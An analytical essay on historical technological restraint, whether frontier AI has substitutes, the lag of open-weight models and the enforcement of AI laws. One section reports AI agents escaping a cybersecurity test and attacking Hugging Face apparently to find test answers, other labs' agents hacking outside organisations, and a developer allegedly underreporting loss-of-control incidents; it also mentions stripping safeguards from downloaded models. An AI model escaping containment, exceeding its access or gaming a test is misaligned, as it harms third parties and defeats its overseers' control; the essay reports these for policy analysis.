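Nearly every country has renounced chemical weapons. A sceptic can reply that armies gave up little. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1% of the military dead. Explosives killed more reliably, because gas depended on the wind and troops could put on masks.

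This account works reasonably well when one modern army uses chemical weapons against another, but less well for attacks on people without masks, such as Iraq's in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors visit factories and watch countries destroy their stocks. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, so inspections have not guaranteed compliance.

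The two superpowers made different choices about biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, when the United States had nuclear weapons that could serve the same purpose. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without any inspections, and secretly expanded its biological programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992.

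Soviet planners evidently saw some use in these weapons, since they devoted so much effort to them. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons as a substitute, so substitutes cannot explain why only one of them stopped. The lack of inspections made Soviet cheating easier, but the United States gave up its programme without inspections too. American leaders may have valued the weapons less, or feared that their example would encourage poorer countries to build them.

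### Human cloning

Since scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, dozens of countries have banned attempts to create a cloned child. No one has confirmed a successful attempt, even though the United States has no federal ban.

Barnett and colleagues attribute the restraint on human cloning to its slow benefits, which is plausible for a government that wants cloned scientists or soldiers. But a couple who wanted a genetic copy of a dead child would have one nine months after a successful procedure, and pet owners already pay tens of thousands of dollars for cloned dogs. Societies chose to forbid human cloning even though some people would pay for it now.

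The choice was fairly easy, though. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few doctors would risk that failure rate with women and babies. Most couples who want children also have other options, such as fertility treatment with donated eggs or sperm. Human cloning is therefore good evidence that restraint can last for a generation when demand is small and the early product is dangerous, but weak evidence about a technology that governments badly want.

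Gene editing is a closer test, because it could let parents avoid passing on some inherited diseases. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

### Nuclear power

Barnett and colleagues use nuclear power as their example of a technology with good substitutes. But AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) shows that forgoing it was not cheap.

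American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes for plants already under construction. Only two American reactors begun after 1978 have come into service, both in Georgia, where construction started in 2013.

Suppose the country had moved a fifth of its electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear power could have cost $20 less per megawatt-hour under different regulation, which would have saved $16 billion a year. The $20 is a rough guess that assumes American construction costs could fall a long way towards South Korean ones. The switch would also have prevented about 20,000 deaths a year, because coal smoke causes about 25 deaths per million megawatt-hours. Replacing gas instead would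 have saved little money directly and prevented about 2,000 deaths a year.

These costs fell mostly on people who had no say in the decision. A power company could burn coal without paying for the lung disease it caused, so the substitute was cheap for the company despite its cost to everyone else. A company's compliance cost predicts whether it will obey, but that cost can be much smaller than what society loses.

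Substitutes made it easier to refuse nuclear power, but politics decided whether a country did. France, Germany and Italy could all buy coal and gas, yet they chose differently. France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate, and came to get about 70% of its electricity from it. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed all four of its plants. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

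Restraint may also weaken as demand grows. The US government is now speeding up approval of reactors to supply data centres with electricity, which the AI Now Institute warns against in *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*.

### Replies to the claim of inevitability

Some critics reject the argument as well as the examples. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published in October 2025, objects that Barnett and colleagues change their claim halfway through. They begin by saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they become possible, and end up defending this only for technologies with overwhelming advantages. (Drago has a commercial interest too. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to help individual people compete with automation.)

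Drago also argues that people can build a missing substitute on purpose. Wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels for decades, but governments and investors supported them until they could. He says renewable energy provides close to half of all electricity, but the share is nearer a third. His point still stands, and something similar happened with refrigerants after the Montreal Protocol. But the energy example does not show that countries can hold back a technology while nothing else matches it, because most countries kept burning coal while they waited for wind and solar to become competitive.

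Drago's most damaging objection is that the claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can decide whether a technology's advantages were decisive by looking at whether anyone developed it. Barnett and colleagues could answer him by saying in advance which technologies have decisive advantages and by what date each should arrive.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds two cases outside weapons and energy. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Drug companies could have tested Covid vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, but no such trial took place until regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process. AI Impacts concludes that social norms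 can hold back valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules back them up.

The main weakness of these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it is unclear who would have profited. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, but a company that cooled it could not charge everyone who benefited. If Pfizer had finished its vaccine a month earlier, it might have saved many lives without earning much more. AI developers can sell what they make, so AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make restraint harder.

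### The selection problem

Maas argues in his essay for Verfassungsblog that technologies nobody builds tend to appear in history books only as footnotes. For example, Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Few people have heard of the planned weapon because nobody built it.

Suppose governments tried to hold back 40 technologies and succeeded with 20. Historians know about all 20 failures because the products are everywhere, but they have found records of only five successes. Restraint would appear to have worked in five of the 25 known cases, or 20%, when the true rate was 50%.

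Later observers may also misread the successes they do find. When a government drops a project because it is dangerous, people tend to assume afterwards that the technology would never have worked. Sometimes they are right. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many still need proper analysis.

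Collecting examples of restraint creates the opposite bias. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for candidate cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work, then studies a promising one. This method can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

Hindsight also affects judgements about substitutes, because someone who knows the outcome can choose the description that fits it. Because armies stopped using poison gas, it is easy to say that explosives replaced it. If they had kept using it, historians might now say that nothing else could clear a trench so well. Likewise, nuclear weapons have no substitute if a country wants to destroy cities, but a reliable ally can be a substitute if the country mainly wants protection.

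### What a fair test would need

In these cases, governments never agreed in advance that a technology would be decisive and then tried to stop everyone from developing it. Some proposals for an AI treaty would require that, so there is no close historical precedent for their success or failure. AI Impacts adds that most of the global pauses it has found lasted about 50 years. Those pauses are useful evidence about a pause of a century, but not about one meant to last a thousand years.

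In a fair test, researchers would search old forecasts, patent files and military plans for technologies that experts expected to matter, including those since forgotten. Graders who did not know the outcomes would then use only documents from the time to judge how large and quick the advantages looked, who would receive them, what the best alternative cost and what inspectors could have seen. They would also record whether governments wanted to prevent, delay, contain or regulate the technology.

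A separate group would check what had happened after 10, 25 and 50 years. A ban that held for 50 years would then count as 50 years of restraint, even if it later failed. If Barnett and colleagues are right, prevention should have failed nearly always for technologies that looked decisive and irreplaceable, and much less often for the rest. The technologies compared would have to be equally easy to monitor. Otherwise, a case like encryption would count as evidence about substitutes, even though prevention may have failed because anyone could copy it.

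## Does frontier AI have a substitute?

The alternatives to frontier AI are on sale now, so anyone can check directly how well they substitute for it. Barnett and colleagues compare AI with nuclear weapons because they think nothing else can do what AI does. That is probably true of AI as a whole, but few proposals would restrict all of it. The alternatives look much better when a rule covers only the newest models, or only the riskiest ways of building them.

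| What the rule restricts | Permitted substitute | Evading substitute | Who is left worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | Human labour and ordinary software | A model someone has already downloaded | Almost everyone who relies on AI |
| The newest models | Earlier or cheaper models | A foreign model that the rule does not reach | Users with the hardest tasks |
| Training above a limit | Existing models, smaller ones and narrow systems | A model trained abroad or in secret | Developers and states that want a lead |
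| Unsafe practices | A similar model with tests and safeguards | A model whose safeguards someone has removed | People who want the dangerous uses |

Human labour can be a reasonable substitute for frontier AI in some work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that their employer, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate those jobs. A group like that could keep publishing without AI, though more slowly, but a company that uses AI to answer a million customers a day could not hire enough people to replace it.

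### Aguirre's case for Tool AI

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people can have most of what they want from AI without building the kind he fears. He is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that has all three at or above the level of the best humans. He would ban AGI for now and develop "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties or has them only to a degree that people can control. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go far better than any human but can do nothing else.

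Anthony Aguirre adds in *Engineering the future*, the chapter on alternatives in *Keep The Future Human*, that developers could combine several limited components into one powerful system while people monitor what passes between them. If a system acts on its own, he thinks its makers should have to estimate how likely it is to fail and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. He also hopes for mathematical proofs, such as a proof that a person can always switch a system off. Such proofs work today only for simple properties of short programs.

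He expects the loss from stopping at tools to be surprisingly small. People have barely begun to use the models they have, and many of the best systems for speech, images and scientific prediction are already narrow. The world already has biologists and chemists, so he would give them better tools instead of replacing them. He admits that cures for diseases would come later and that this is a real loss, but he thinks humanity can build AGI once someone has shown how to do it safely, and that almost everyone will still benefit. "Almost everyone" is too generous if the delay is long, because roughly 60 million people die each year and some of them might have lived to see a cure.

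Tool AI also depends on closing off a substitute that evades the rules. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so Keep The Future Human calls for strong restrictions on which models developers may release publicly. It said in March 2025 that tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the best systems of the day, but tools have since moved beyond that level. On the capability index kept by Epoch AI, the research group where Mantell and Stewart work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model from February 2025, scores 142. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores 152.

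### Why full automation might win anyway

Barnett and colleagues object that tools will always depend on human time. This matters because, if a person must do a share *s* of the work on every job, output per person can rise by a factor of at most 1/*s*, however fast the AI is. Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a contract. An AI tool drafts it instantly, but the lawyer still spends an hour checking the draft. She can now produce ten contracts in the time one used to take, and no improvement in the drafting will raise that number. If a company skips the check, only its computing capacity limits how many contracts it can produce.

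Whether this company wins depends on how much the lawyer's check is worth to clients. They may gladly pay for it if one unchecked contract in fifty contains a ruinous mistake, but they won't if the AI makes fewer mistakes than she does. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, so the disagreement is about how long human judgement will remain worth paying for.

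The two sides also answer different questions, so both could be right. Aguirre describes what people could have if a rule kept everyone to tools, and Barnett's side describes what would win without such a rule. Tool AI might cure most diseases and still lose to full automation wherever the two compete commercially. A law firm that uses tools loses clients to automated firms only if other firms are allowed to automate, so Tool AI is a much better substitute under a rule that covers all competitors than under one that covers only some.

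### What users pay for the newest model

No one seems to have published a good estimate of the elasticity of demand for the newest models, or reliable figures for how much people use each one. The only data available are scattered prices.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a long test run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, or its successor, Opus 4.6. Customers could switch to the newer model without paying more, so their switching doesn't show how much extra they would have paid for it.

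Open-weight models were much cheaper. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from DeepSeek, which is also Chinese. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. The gap is smaller for American models built to be cheap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks and found that V4 cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

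Many customers still pay for the expensive models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, estimate that Anthropic's annual revenue rate was above $65 billion in August, although they thought two new open-weight models could do many of the same coding tasks. Buyers may badly want the best model. It is equally possible that they value reliable service, distrust Chinese software, or had not yet switched because the rival models were only weeks old.

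How much a better model is worth should vary a great deal with the task. For a buyer who can tell when a model has failed, the extra value per task is roughly

(increase in success rate) × (cost of a failure)

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an idea of how much the gap between models varies by task. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%, a gap of about 4 points. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%, a gap of 36 points. Suppose those gaps carried over to paid work and each failure cost $100 to fix. GPT-5.5 would then be worth about $4 more per science question and $36 more per program. If it cost $9 more per task, about the difference between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 above, a sensible buyer would use GPT-5.5 for the programs and GLM-5.2 for the questions.

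Demand for one company's newest model is probably elastic even if demand for frontier models in general is not. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that on their group's index, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, just behind another Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, which tied for first. A customer who lost access to any one of these four could have switched to a very similar model.

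### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model can be a permitted or an evading substitute, depending on the rule. If the United States paused work on new models at home, an American company could still legally download a Chinese one. If the rule is meant to stop AI from helping with cyberattacks, the same model with its safeguards removed is an evading substitute. AISI stresses that developers cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

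Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, compared with an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The test was lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the data, and counted an open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

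Even six months may understate how far open-weight models lag. Epoch AI points out that leading companies do not always release their best models, and that open-weight models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. For example, Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

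The lag also depends on the kind of work. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models.

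Later estimates fall in much the same range. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index on 3 December.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability | Lag in months |
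|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | July | Cyber | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual reasoning | About 7 |
| Barry | October | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December | General | About 3 |

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was further behind, at about eight months. Some of the variation between estimates depends on when the lag is measured. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a company that refuses to use Chinese models has to accept roughly twice the lag.

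It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended one index's trend line and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days, from a related index, is for 3 December itself. For some tasks, though, the lag may already be zero. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

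### What a short lag does to a rule

Suppose a company gets $100,000 of value a month from the newest model, and each month of progress adds $2,000 to that amount. If a rule delayed each release by four months, the company would get $92,000 a month instead of $100,000, a loss of 8%. Most companies could tolerate that loss, and few would break the law to avoid it.

Under a freeze, by contrast, the loss keeps growing. After two years without progress, the company would still get $100,000 a month, when it could have had $148,000. Last year's model is therefore a good substitute when a rule only slows progress, but it becomes a worse one the longer a freeze lasts.

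The same short lag makes a rule on one country's developers easier to escape. If the United States alone froze its developers' models, foreign open-weight models might draw level in three to eight months, and users would then gain by switching. It could take longer, because the lag shows how fast these developers follow others, and they would probably slow down with no one to copy. Some of them may rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and all of them can see which ideas have worked for the leaders.

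Restrictions already push some users toward open-weight models. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that their security company tests these models partly because closed ones may fall under export controls or refuse security work. This is one company with a product to sell, but its reasoning is what the economics of evasion would predict. Governments can also leave open-weight models out of their oversight. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber reviews of certain closed frontier models but reportedly does not cover open ones.

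An attacker needs the newest model even less than an ordinary user does, because any model good enough for the attack will do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A rule that covers only the newest closed models may do little more than give defenders some months to prepare, though those months can matter a lot to a hospital that uses them to fix its software.

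### Developers and states want a lead

A user who writes reports with last year's model is no worse off when someone else gets a better one, unless the two compete. But a developer is worse off as soon as a rival releases a better model, because its customers can leave. An older model is therefore a poor substitute for a developer, since much of what it gains from a new model comes from being ahead of its rivals.

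For this reason, a limit that binds every developer costs each of them less than one that binds a single firm. Suppose two equal developers are each about to release a new model. If both release, each gains $1 billion a year from new uses. If only one does, it also takes $2 billion of business from the other.

| | Rival releases | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases | Gains $1 billion | Gains $3 billion |
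| Developer holds back | Loses $2 billion | No change |

Without a rule, both release and each gains $1 billion. If a rule binds only one of them, that one loses $2 billion instead, so the rule costs it $3 billion. A rule that binds both leaves each where it started, so it costs each $1 billion. If new uses were worth nothing and the only gain came from taking the lead, the shared rule would cost them nothing. Thomas Schelling made a similar point in 1973 about ice hockey players, who went without helmets to keep a small advantage but might have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

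The shared rule is easier for developers to support but no easier to enforce. If a rule binds only one developer, breaking it turns that developer's $2 billion loss into a $1 billion gain. Under the shared rule, a developer that secretly breaks it while its rival obeys gains $3 billion. The gain from breaking the rule is $3 billion in both cases, so the expected penalty has to be just as large. An industry that sincerely asks for a common limit may still need close inspection.

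The same reasoning applies to states, with military power in place of revenue. Barnett and colleagues warn that a country that holds back will fall behind, so it has a strong reason to reject a limit on itself alone, but a much weaker reason to reject one on every country. But if every country had to stop at the level of today's best AI, the followers could keep improving until they reached it, and an American lead of a few months would disappear in about that time. A government that values its lead would see this as a loss even if no country cheated.

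Aguirre argues that the lead is not worth having, because he expects AGI to take power from whoever builds it. In his view, whichever of the United States and China wins the race will be the first to lose control. Officials who believed this would give up little by accepting a limit. But it is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist, and a government that thinks it can control them will still want the lead.

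### Measurements that would settle the premise

The most useful experiment would be for a large AI developer or reseller to charge randomly chosen customers different prices for the newest model while keeping the prices of older ones fixed. It could then record who switches to an older model, who switches to a rival's and who pays the higher price, and use the results to estimate the elasticity of demand. If a 10% price rise led a third of customers to switch to last year's model, the claim that frontier AI has no substitute would be wrong for most users. Interruptions in service offer a cruder test. Companies that suddenly lost access to a model, as happened when Claude Fable 5 was suspended, could report what they used instead, how much work they failed to finish and whether they went back afterwards.

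To measure the lag properly, researchers would need private tests based on paid work, repeated every few months, and confidential access to models that the leading companies have not released. They should also record how much each open-weight model learned from the outputs of closed ones, because that helps predict what its developer would do if the leading companies stopped.

Companies could test Tool AI as a substitute by randomly assigning similar teams either to let AI finish jobs alone or to have a person approve each important step, then comparing output, mistakes and cost. They would need to repeat the trial every year, because a single result would soon be out of date. If the automated teams' lead grew each year, even after subtracting the cost of their mistakes, that would support Barnett's view. Aguirre's tools would look like a real alternative if the gap stayed small as models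 improved.

The revenue a developer loses to a rival in the weeks after the rival releases a better model should indicate how much the developer's lead was worth. Governments have no comparable revenue, but their bargaining positions could indicate how much they value a lead. A government that mainly wants the benefits of AI should be willing to discuss a limit that inspectors can verify and that also binds its rivals. If it refuses to discuss even that, it probably mainly wants to stay ahead.

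## What frontier AI rules cost and how they have been enforced

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all adopted laws on frontier AI, and the US government had briefly cut off access to two models. Most of these rules require developers to disclose information or do safety work, which makes them closer to reporting duties than to bans. No government has capped or banned the training of frontier models.

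| Rule | What it requires | Who enforces it | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor, voluntarily | Nobody has legal power to | Six companies signed in September |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, reports on new models and incidents | State attorney general | No known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar plans and reports | State attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
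| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar plans and reports, plus a yearly audit | State authorities | No known penalty |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, and for the riskiest models testing and security | European Commission | Requests for information, no known fine |
| EU ban on "nudification" systems | Keep them off the market | National authorities and the Commission | Began on 2 December |
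| US order on two Anthropic models | No access for foreign nationals | Commerce Department | Obeyed at once, lifted after 18 days |

### Reporting duties in three states

SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Large developers must publish a safety plan and review it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must also publish a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

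New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats, according to the technology trade group CCIA. The final law reduced them to $1 million and $3 million.

Illinois followed in mid-2026 and added a yearly independent audit for large developers, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). If Gujarat's experience is a guide, the value of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

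AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It is a modest demand, since leading developers published safety plans before the laws required them. Even so, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement, and on 29 September 2026 he signed one with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company that ignored it would risk only its reputation and the goodwill of the White House, though that goodwill may matter a great deal to a company that needs federal contracts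 or permits.

### The European Union's wider powers

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer must document its model, tell companies that build on it what it can do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose large-scale risks must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that an open licence does not exempt a developer from these extra duties, and that models released before August 2025 have longer to comply.

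The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to fix problems and order a model off the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

In late August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Developers can be fined for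 misleading answers, and the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until August. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend roughly this order, with cooperation before enforcement, though so far the Commission has not publicly fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these rules.

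The EU has also begun to enforce a ban that is not specific to frontier AI. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a separate law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading. Starting with these companies is sensible because many small developers can make the apps, but most people find them through a few app stores and platforms.

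### The attack that the laws did not anticipate

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

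California decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill two years earlier, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, now calls the veto a mistake.

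Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents also hacked outside organisations. OpenAI had not put all the models involved on the market, and some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this interpretation could lead to the first legal fights.

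Detection was also weak. 高 quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Fines do little to deter violations if regulators find out about them only if the violator announces them.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, after publicly disclosing only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem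 that every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, but it could count many more, such as one for every user OpenAI misled. The larger threats are that a judge could make OpenAI surrender profits and change how it works. The state requests both, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

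The attack also increased support for stricter rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Two days after filing the suit, California published recommendations for safety standards, continuing oversight and emergency measures (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

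In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but say California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack supports both points, because it produced the sort of evidence the law was meant to collect but didn't.

### Estimates of compliance cost

The most popular estimate of what AI rules cost was not made for frontier developers. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) says that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) give the same figure as an upper estimate for the EU AI Act and trace it to a 2021 paper.

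In 2021 the Act was still a draft, and its costly duties applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) report an estimate that these systems made up 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market, and note that the draft did not class general-purpose models as high-risk. Figures of 6% to 10% from the same debate have the same limitation.

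The 17% figure came from an example system that cost about €170,000, so compliance would have added about €29,000. Applying the same percentage to a $1 billion training run gives $170 million, but there is no reason to expect documentation or audit costs to grow in proportion to chip costs.

No comparable estimate for frontier developers seems to exist. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53 could impose heavy compliance burdens but gives no figure. A rough calculation can show which costs are likely to matter. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, and employs 100 compliance staff at $500,000 each. The staff cost $50 million a year, about 0.14% of revenue. If a required test delays a new model by ten days, and the model would have earned an extra $30 million a day in profit, the delay costs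 $300 million, six times the annual cost of the compliance staff.

Disclosure can be expensive too if it reveals something valuable. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The argument is plausible, though a company in a lawsuit has reason to exaggerate. A public reporting duty could cost a developer more than an audit, because an auditor can keep what it learns confidential.

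### What a fine of 3% can deter

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. The developer in the example would pay at most $1.095 billion. Skipping the required test would let it release its model ten days earlier and gain $300 million, so the fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught and fined were above 27%. The longer the delay it could avoid, the higher this chance would have to be.

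| Days gained by skipping the test | Extra profit | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $150 million | 14% |
| 10 | $300 million | 27% |
| 20 | $600 million | 55% |
| 40 | $1.2 billion | Not possible |

The fine is even weaker against a fast-growing company, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of current revenue. But the €15 million alternative, which exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million, may ruin a small developer.

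State fines are much smaller. California can seek at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, which the developer in the example earns in about 14 minutes. That fine alone would not deter a violation that brought a profitable model to market even an hour earlier. A company might still obey to protect its reputation, or because a published safety plan makes it easier to sue the company for misleading the public.

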